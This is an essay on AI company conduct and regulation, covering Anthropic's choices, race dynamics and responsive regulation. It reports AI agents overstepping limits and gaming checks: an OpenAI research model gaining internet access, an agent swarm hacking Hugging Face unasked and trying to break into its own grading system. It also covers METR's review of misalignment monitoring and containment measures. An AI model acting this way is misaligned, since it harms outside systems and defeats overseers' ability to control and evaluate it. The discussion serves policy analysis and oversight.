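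Unlike a typical whistleblower, Coxon was mainly objecting to something both companies do openly, so his resignation adds little to what was already known about their conduct. It does show that someone who saw the work from inside thought it dangerous enough to leave over. Many of his former colleagues saw the same work and stayed, and an outsider can't easily tell whose judgment was better.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's comments while still employed there. He put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, though he said the risk from current models was low. This is good evidence about one part of Anthropic's conduct, because a company that wanted to hide the danger from the public would be unlikely to let a senior researcher publish such an estimate. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that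 Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

If Hubinger's estimate is right, Anthropic is knowingly helping to build a technology with a sizable chance of killing everyone alive. Whether that is monstrous or responsible depends on whether someone worse would build it anyway, and the company's conduct can't settle that question.

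### Refusing the Pentagon

In the first half of 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The Pentagon also designated it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's year. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported that a judge denied the company's appeal and that the blacklisting went ahead, banning Anthropic from working with the US military.

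Anthropic's refusal to drop a stated limit when a powerful customer wanted it gone is probably the best single piece of evidence in any AI company's favor. The penalty went beyond one lost sale, and Anthropic had little reason to expect the government to back down.

The limit was narrow, however. Around the same time, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the campaign against Iran. He admitted he didn't know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The company kept its rule even though doing so hurt it, but the rule allowed a great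 deal. It's hard to see how a supplier could enforce any rule about weapons if it doesn't know how its customer used the product.

The refusal may also have had commercial benefits. SAN suggests that the ban might put off some investors and attract others. By November Anthropic was able to sell shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the dispute evidently hadn't ruined the company, though nobody knows what the valuation would have been without it.

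### Slowing down

Anthropic has also held back products. Its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. The company kept the model from the public and in June released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The delay presumably lost the company sales, but having a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

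OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause was short, but leaving that much computing capacity idle for eleven days is expensive, and OpenAI used the time to fix the problem. The company deserves credit for its response but not for prevention, particularly since its models had already hacked into outside systems that summer.

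On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic made this decision without agreement from anyone else, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause even if others did not. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

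In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The gap isn't surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, dangerous capabilities would arrive only about a month later at most.

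The estimate is about the delay's effects, and the delay could still be good evidence about Anthropic's character. But it's weaker evidence if Anthropic's leaders knew the delay would make little difference, and they understand the pace of AI research as well as anybody does.

### Keeping control of the models

The most useful evidence on competence is a review by METR, a research group that Anthropic lists among its outside evaluators. In July 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave less credit to the company's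 safeguards and alignment training.

That reason matters because models keep getting more capable. If safeguards are adequate only because current models are limited, they will soon need to be stronger. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the public version of the review leaves out.

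The review reflects badly on Anthropic's competence but fairly well on its openness. The company wrote down its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to criticize it, and METR saw material that the public didn't. A company that published nothing would have avoided the criticism, so it is risky to compare companies by counting embarrassing findings.

A company's governance determines whether anyone can act on findings like these. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. Anthropic got the highest governance grade, a B, but it was still a private company when it was graded. It has since gone public, and its workforce has grown past 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told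 Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

### What the products have done

Google DeepMind's hurricane model provides one of the clearest measured benefits from any of these companies. *Nature* published it in August 2026. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people in a storm's path roughly an extra day to prepare or leave. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared it with the center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well.

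People can want Google's weather forecast without liking the company. But the forecast comes from a specialized weather model, and a government could restrict the training of frontier models without affecting it. The weather model's success is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of AI, though it is weak evidence of how carefully Google develops Gemini.

The harms are harder to measure. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A court would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data, according to cybersecurity researchers cited by the AI Now Institute. Anthropic didn't want this to happen, so these crimes are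 evidence about its safeguards and effects more than about its aims.

The companies' net effect can't be calculated by adding up these benefits and harms, because the largest possible benefit and the largest possible harm haven't happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This isn't necessarily a judgment of its character, because the leading company is the most likely to build the first model that nobody can control, even if it is also the most careful.

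### The MisAnthropic Statement, charge by charge

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to the organizers' own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree on anything about AI. They include safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

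The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the charges are true. Many signers, such as the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, are brilliant but have no obvious special knowledge of Anthropic. Others have something at stake, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The four charges have to be judged on the evidence for each.

**Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first."** Most of this is undisputed. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, and in June it published a report on its own progress toward recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic pitched this work to investors as a core advantage. Amodei denies that his strategy is to get there first, and his six-week delay, announced twelve days after the Statement,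 lends some support to his denial. But a company can slow down at times and still be racing, and Anthropic remains at or near the front.

**It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.** Anthropic does talk about safety to all three groups. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that just before trading opened, Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" was in Anthropic's DNA. The company raised $81.3 billion in the offering. Talking about safety is a fault only if it misleads people. The *AI Safety Index* supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but METR's review undercuts any suggestion that the problem is under control. The talk therefore misleads investors if they take it to mean that Anthropic is safe, rather than safer than its rivals.

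One criticism of Anthropic is that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." It did weaken them by removing the pause commitment, but "quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and its chief science officer explained the change to the press.

**It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation."** This refers at least partly to the federal bill that Anthropic drafted. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the main alternative in Congress. But Anthropic also supported SB 53, which binds Anthropic itself. It is also easier to show that a rule would help a company than to show that the company asked for it for that reason.

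An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company to Nolan with a version of Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument, that a careful company that also makes money pushes its rivals to compete over safety. This more or less answers the second charge, but it doesn't address the weakened pledge or the bill.

Together, the charges are better evidence for the Statement's claim that Anthropic isn't safe in an absolute sense than for its explanation of why. The signers accuse the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Outsiders can partly check the charge of recklessness, because it concerns risks taken and precautions skipped, but the charge of attempting to amass power is about what Anthropic's leaders want.

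### From conduct to motive

Outsiders can see that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, removed a promise and delayed a training run, but not why. Nearly everything on the list can be explained by either noble or selfish motives. A company whose customers and recruits value its reputation for safety has commercial reasons to act much as a sincere company would.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that its leaders are sincere only if sincere leaders would have been more likely to refuse than leaders who were merely protecting a valuable reputation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sincere leaders would have refused 80 percent of the time and reputation-minded ones 40 percent. For someone who started out thinking the two motives equally likely, the refusal then raises the probability of sincerity from one half to two thirds, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

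Repeating the calculation for the withheld model and then for the six-week delay would make sincerity look more certain than it is, because these aren't independent pieces of evidence. If a concern for reputation explains one of them, it probably explains some of the others too. The same caution applies to critics who count a weakened pledge, a hidden safeguard and a self-serving bill as separate proof of greed, when race pressure might explain all three.

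Large sacrifices that a company didn't expect anyone to notice would be better evidence of its motives. Internal messages disclosed in lawsuits can provide such evidence, as can outside reviewers who see material withheld from the public. In the one example here, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the withheld material.

For many purposes, it is enough to know what a company did without knowing why. An official deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's voluntary policy can learn a good deal from how the company rewrote it when rivals pressed ahead, whatever Kaplan was thinking at the time. The harder problem is that every test so far has been mild compared with the ones the companies predict. Anthropic has given up a contract and at least six weeks, but nobody has yet seen whether it or any of its rivals would give up the lead for good.

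## Why good companies may need regulating as much as bad ones

A legislature doesn't have to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI would give up the lead for good. There is an argument for binding rules that holds even if the people running both companies are sincere:

1. Much of the harm that a frontier AI company might cause would be an externality, falling on people who had no say in its decisions.
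2. Race pressure penalizes a company for any caution that its rivals don't match.
3. A company's leaders and owners change, and their successors may care less.
4. The danger depends heavily on the least careful company that can build a powerful model, and only a rule that covers everyone will bind that company.

So binding rules are justified even if everyone now in charge means well and has done nothing wrong. This conclusion is fairly modest because it leaves open which rules to adopt. They could be anything from a required safety plan to a halt on development.

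A small example of the first premise occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, warns that essential systems are at risk if researchers can't reliably prevent their models from going rogue. Kind executives may care about those systems as much as their own. But they still have to estimate the danger, and people who think it is enormous, or who doubt they could reduce it, are less likely to start an AI company. As a result, the people making decisions about a risk to everybody tend to be optimists.

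Competition between AI companies penalizes only some kinds of caution. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they are much less likely to notice three extra months of testing for dangers to other people. A rival that skips those months gets the customers and recruits first.

Anthropic's owners now include public shareholders. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before the share sale. People who invested for that reason may be decent, but they didn't invest expecting a long delay. A company can also change course under the same leaders, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause alone while its founders were still in charge.

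The fourth premise explains why praising the best company doesn't help much. That company responds most to appeals to conscience, but it also needs them least.

### Hume's knaves and Madison's angels

The idea that institutions shouldn't depend on good character is much older than AI. In his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that, when designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The constitution should then be designed so that even a knave serves the public by pursuing that interest.

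Hume didn't think everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that people are more honest when they act for themselves than when they act for a group, because the fear of disgrace restrains them less when they act together. A man who does something shabby for his party can count on its approval, and he soon learns to ignore its opponents. Hume added that assemblies decide by majority, so if self-interest sways just the majority, the whole assembly acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

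Hume was writing about parliaments, but both points also apply to companies. An engineer who would never endanger a neighbor for money might still help rush a release because her colleagues all admire people who ship on time. And if only two of a board's five members are conscientious, the other three can outvote them, so the board can make the same decisions it would make with no conscientious members.

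James Madison made a similar argument in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed men, the government would need no controls. Since neither is true, he argued, a constitution has to enable the government to control the people and then oblige it to control itself. His method was to divide power among officials who each had a personal motive to resist the others.

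Part of the case for the maxim is that we often can't identify the knaves in advance, and trusting one by mistake may do far more harm than supervising an honest person. This is a good reason to make companies publish true test results, which would burden an honest company only slightly. It is a weaker reason for a halt, which would hurt an honest company as much as a dishonest one and might delay useful medicines, so anyone who wants a halt needs further evidence about the danger.

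### A race between teams that all dread disaster

Hume advised those who design governments to assume bad motives, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which the danger arises even without bad motives.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

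Suppose no team knows how skilled it or any other team is, and all the teams have settled on the same safety level, *s*. One team then considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the winner succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
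- It had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

While the gain is larger than the loss, every team keeps cutting. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ set to 1, the results are:

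| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Full enmity (*e* = 1)** | 50% | 80% |
| **Half enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 60% |

No team in this model is reckless by temperament, and each thinks nothing is worse than a disaster. All of them would also welcome a rule requiring complete safety. The model doesn't include a regulator, but it's easy to add one that enforces this rule. Every team's score then falls by the same amount, so each is as likely to win as before. With two teams and full enmity, each team at the equilibrium has a one-half chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-half chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Under the rule, the winner's AI always works, so the expected payoff is 0.5.

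The teams do have to care who wins, because at zero enmity nobody cuts safety at all. But enmity can have respectable causes as well as vanity or greed. A founder who sincerely believes that a rival would put a working superintelligence to terrible uses has a high *e*, and the formula gives the same result whatever the founder's motive.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about skill can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own skill, and it is also 67 percent if each knows everyone's. When all the skills are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would have reason to cut corners and overtake it. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes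 almost no precautions. This somewhat weakens the case for more disclosure, but the harmful knowledge in the model is about capabilities, not the results of safety tests.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, more teams make the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough not to need to cut corners.

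The model shows that good motives aren't enough to rule out a dangerous race, but its percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one finishing line, and safety work never improves the product. Nobody knows what μ or *e* would be for the real industry.

### One careful company and one careless one

The teams in that model all behave alike, so it leaves out the case people argue about, where one company is better than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 5 percent if a careful company builds the first very powerful AI and 20 percent if a careless one does. The careful company has a 50 percent chance of winning if it races and 10 percent if it pauses.

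| | Calculation | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **The careful company races** | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| **The careful company pauses** | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% | 18.5% |
| **A rule makes both companies careful** | 5%, whoever wins | 5% |

On these numbers, a conscientious person running the careful company should race, because that is the better of her two options. The risk would still be two and a half times the 5 percent it would be under the rule. Her good character lowers the risk, since a careless person in her place would leave it at 20 percent, but she can't get it down to 5 percent by herself.

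Her decision also assumes that racing doesn't make her own company less careful. If racing raises its risk above 17 percent, pausing becomes better, because 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 20% is 18.5 percent, the same as the risk if she pauses. The margin is smaller if the careless company also cuts more corners when somebody is chasing it, as it probably will. Suppose that racing raises the careful company's risk to 12 percent and the careless one's to 26. The overall risk is then 19 percent, and she should have paused. She has to estimate these figures herself while running a company that has an interest in racing.

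The third row shows the overall risk if the rule works perfectly. If the rule lowered the careless company's risk only to 12 percent, the overall risk would be 8.5 percent, still lower than anything the careful company could achieve alone.

### What people inside the companies asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that makes roughly this argument about their own employers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask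 the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

A copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Nolan (2026) reported the total a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August it was 1,324, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement,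 but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

By one estimate based on LinkedIn figures, the signers made up about 10 percent of the staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. It is also convenient for people in a lucrative business to believe that they would slow down if their rivals let them. But the signers were asking for tools that a government could later use against their own employers, and people looking for an excuse don't usually do that. Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

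Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary and that any company slowing down alone would lose too much. A true prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each company would do better by racing whatever the others did, so it would cheat on an agreement to slow down even if all the others kept it. The companies say they would slow down if the rest did. If they mean it, they mostly need assurance that the others are complying, which inspections could largely provide. Otherwise, inspections would need to be backed by penalties. A legislature can't easily tell whether the companies mean it, but it can write a law that includes both inspections and penalties.

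Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the staff statement by calling for a slowdown now. His essay appeared on September 12, three days after Coxon resigned, and gave two reasons. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

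He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
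- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators by itself. They may be intrusive, but they don't stop the company from training its next model on schedule, whereas a limit on speed would. So in September Anthropic did alone what it could do without falling behind and asked for coordination on the rest, as the second premise would suggest. The training delay it announced in November is a partial exception.

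Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening. Their agreement was not binding, and Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that the companies could act together like the oil producers' cartel, because tech executives are so competitive and Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part. Zuckerberg runs Meta, whose chief AI scientist had signed the July statement.

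Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still objects to the plan. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office, with the same skills as the people around her and a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He expects a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

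Enron is an awkward example for Karpf, because the law already required it to have an outside auditor. The trouble was that Enron chose and paid Andersen, for consulting as well as the audit. A legal requirement isn't enough if the company still picks and pays its inspector, as developers will under Illinois's new law. Karpf may also be too pessimistic about voluntary evaluators, since a month after he wrote, METR published its harsh review of Anthropic's risk report. But Anthropic can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, and it would be most tempted to do so when the evaluators had found something serious.

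### Lawsuits and reputations

One objection is that existing law already deals with race pressure. Outsiders harmed by a company can sue it, which makes the harm a cost to the company. Courts don't have to predict which precautions will matter, and they leave alone companies that do no harm. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively to hold AI companies liable.

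This works reasonably well when the victim is identifiable and the company can pay, but badly for catastrophes, because bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public but not for the owners. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by making companies carry insurance, but that would itself be a regulation, and no insurer could cover the worst cases.

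Courts also base damages on the harm done and give little weight to harm narrowly missed. The attack on Hugging Face cost very little, so any damages would probably be small. But if Amodei is right, it was a warning of something that could cost hundreds of billions. A regulator can act on such a warning before the larger harm happens, which a court mostly cannot do.

Reputation might also lead companies to behave well without regulation. Amodei compares the pressure on companies to copy one another's good practices to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts a good example from September. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would have independent evaluators too, though no law required it.

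But reputational pressure depends on a company having a reputation to protect. xAI and Mistral both got an F in the *AI Safety Index* and carried on. Such pressure also works best on practices that outsiders can see, and much of what matters happens inside the company before release. It seems to have limits even for companies that care about their image. In September, the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

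### When the regulator is the knave

If Hume's maxim applies to executives, it applies to officials too. They may be ignorant, vindictive or looking for their next job, and Karpf's point about salaries is at least as true of civil servants as of evaluators. Officials can also do damage that no company could, because people can't switch to a competing regulator.

The record of 2026 gives this worry some support and suggests that the government is not necessarily wiser than the companies. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, in effect punishing caution. In June the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. When Amodei called for pacing in September, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a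 strong and smart president, as Grech reports.

However, officials did all this without any comprehensive AI statute. If Congress doesn't pass one, they will keep the power they already have, with fewer rules about how to use it. A good statute can define violations, make officials publish their reasons and let companies appeal to a court. Clear rules like these protect companies from officials as well as the public from companies. They serve Madison's second task, obliging the government to control itself, which is a reason to write the law carefully. Congressman Josh Gottheimer asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" when he backed the staff statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

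Whether a bad regulator does more harm than good depends on the kind of rule. In the example of the two companies, a clumsy safety standard still helps unless it leaves the overall risk above 12.5 percent. An official who can stop any release at will is more dangerous, because he could block the careful company and leave the careless one alone, which would be worse than having no rule. So this objection seems strongest against broad discretion, and quite weak against requirements to test, disclose and submit to inspection. People who distrust officials can consistently support those requirements while opposing broad discretion.

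### Rivals beyond the law's reach

The objection about China troubles me most because it uses the argument's own fourth premise. If a rule has to bind the least careful company, and that company is in Shenzhen, an American law would not bind it. In the example, a rule that binds only the careful company is the same as the pause, and it raises the risk from 12.5 to 18.5 percent. Trump rejected pacing partly on the ground that it would give China an advantage.

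The objection depends on how close the foreign rival is. Suppose the two companies in the example are both American, and a foreign company as careless as the worse of them can win only if an American rule slows them down. With the rule, the risk is 5 percent if an American company wins and 20 percent if the foreign one does. The rule reduces the overall risk unless it gives the foreign company more than a 50 percent chance of winning. Someone who fears an authoritarian state's victory for other reasons, and counts it as equivalent to a 40 percent risk of disaster, should oppose the rule once that chance exceeds about 21 percent. So people who agree about the companies and the danger of accidents can disagree about the rule because they disagree about China.

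For now, the three companies on the Reuters list of the most advanced developers are all American, so a US law would bind them all. Governments also have some influence over companies abroad. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell models in Europe, though not what they build and use at home. Anthropic wants the US government to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies get computing power, and warns that those companies could otherwise catch up with American ones or overtake them. Closing the loopholes would give American companies more room to slow down, and it would also hurt Anthropic's competitors.

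Cooperation with China is more plausible than it was. In September, the same month that Trump dismissed pacing, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But neither government has agreed to a verified limit on training, which would go much further. It is also hard to pursue cooperation and export controls at once. In the version of the race model where everyone's skill is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Export controls that doubled both America's lead and the enmity would therefore leave the leading company's level of safety unchanged.

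## Where a company's character does bear on how it is regulated

A legislature can decide that frontier AI companies need binding rules without forming any opinion of the people who run them. The officials who apply those rules will find that harder, because they have to decide which companies' reports to believe, which companies to inspect most often, and whether to respond to a violation with a phone call or a prosecution.

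### What a clean report is worth

A regulator learns most of what it knows about an unreleased model from the company that trained it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and that a safe model always gets a clean report. Suppose also that an honest company fails to report a danger 5 percent of the time and a dishonest one 60 percent of the time.

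In a hypothetical example, honest and dishonest companies each build 1,000 models, of which 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. All the safe models get clean reports. Honest companies also give clean reports to 10 of their dangerous models, so a model with a clean report from them has a 10 in 810 chance of being dangerous, or 1.2 percent. Dishonest companies give clean reports to 120 of their dangerous models, so the chance is 120 in 920, or 13 percent, even if the report is identical word for word. If an official thinks, before seeing the report, that the model is equally likely to come from either kind of company, a clean report implies a 130 in 1,730 chance of danger, or 7.5 percent.

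If independent testers examine the model and miss 10 percent of dangers, there is still a 2.4 percent chance (20 in 820) that a model they clear is dangerous, whoever built it.

| Who gives a clean report | Honest company's model | Dishonest company's model |
|---|---|---|
| **The company alone** | 1.2% | 13% |
| **Independent testers alone** | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| **Both** | 0.1% | 1.5% |

So independent testing makes a company's character matter much less. An honest company's own report is still useful, since in this example its staff are better at finding dangers than the outsiders. The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the two sets of testers make unrelated mistakes. When one good tester misses a danger, another is likely to miss it too.

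Outside testers also depend on the company for access. If it gives them a tamer version of the model or leaves out some of the logs, they will miss far more than 10 percent, and the company's honesty matters again. A law that requires independent testing therefore needs to specify what the testers can demand to see.

A company may give a regulator a false clean report because it missed a problem or because it hid one, and the regulator can't tell which from the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for using its August 2026 risk report to reveal embarrassing failures that nobody had forced it to disclose. Over almost a year, for example, 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people ran without the company's filters against biological weapons. Disclosing this was honest, but until Anthropic noticed the mistake, any assurance it gave that the filters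 covered everyone was wrong, however sincere. Mowshowitz also worries about what is missing, since Anthropic calls the published failures only a "representative sample".

If a regulator punishes companies as harshly for failures they report as for failures they hide, companies will learn to hide them. A sensible law would punish hiding a failure much more severely than the failure itself.

### Persuade first, then escalate

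*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents the best-known theory of how to treat honest and dishonest companies differently. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only when threatened and people who thought persuasion works. They proposed a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies.

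The punishments form a pyramid, with the most common response at the bottom. Their example has six steps:

1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil fine;
4. criminal prosecution;
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the license;
6. permanent loss of the license.

The regulator moves to a harsher measure only when a milder one has failed. It seldom uses the harshest, but companies have to believe that it could, because that belief makes them take the mildest measures seriously.

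One argument for starting with persuasion is that, as Ayres and Braithwaite point out, a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everybody will spend more time in court than in mines. The other arguments come largely from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found nursing home managers who did expensive things for their residents even when the legal risk of not doing them was close to zero. Treating such people as crooks insulted them and made them fight. Inspectors who used friendly persuasion also got more information, including tip-offs from staff, which they could use against whoever was cheating.

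Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression from the 1940s, and nobody should apply them to AI companies. Still, his reasoning explains why a regulator might need to be tough on a few companies before it can treat the rest leniently.

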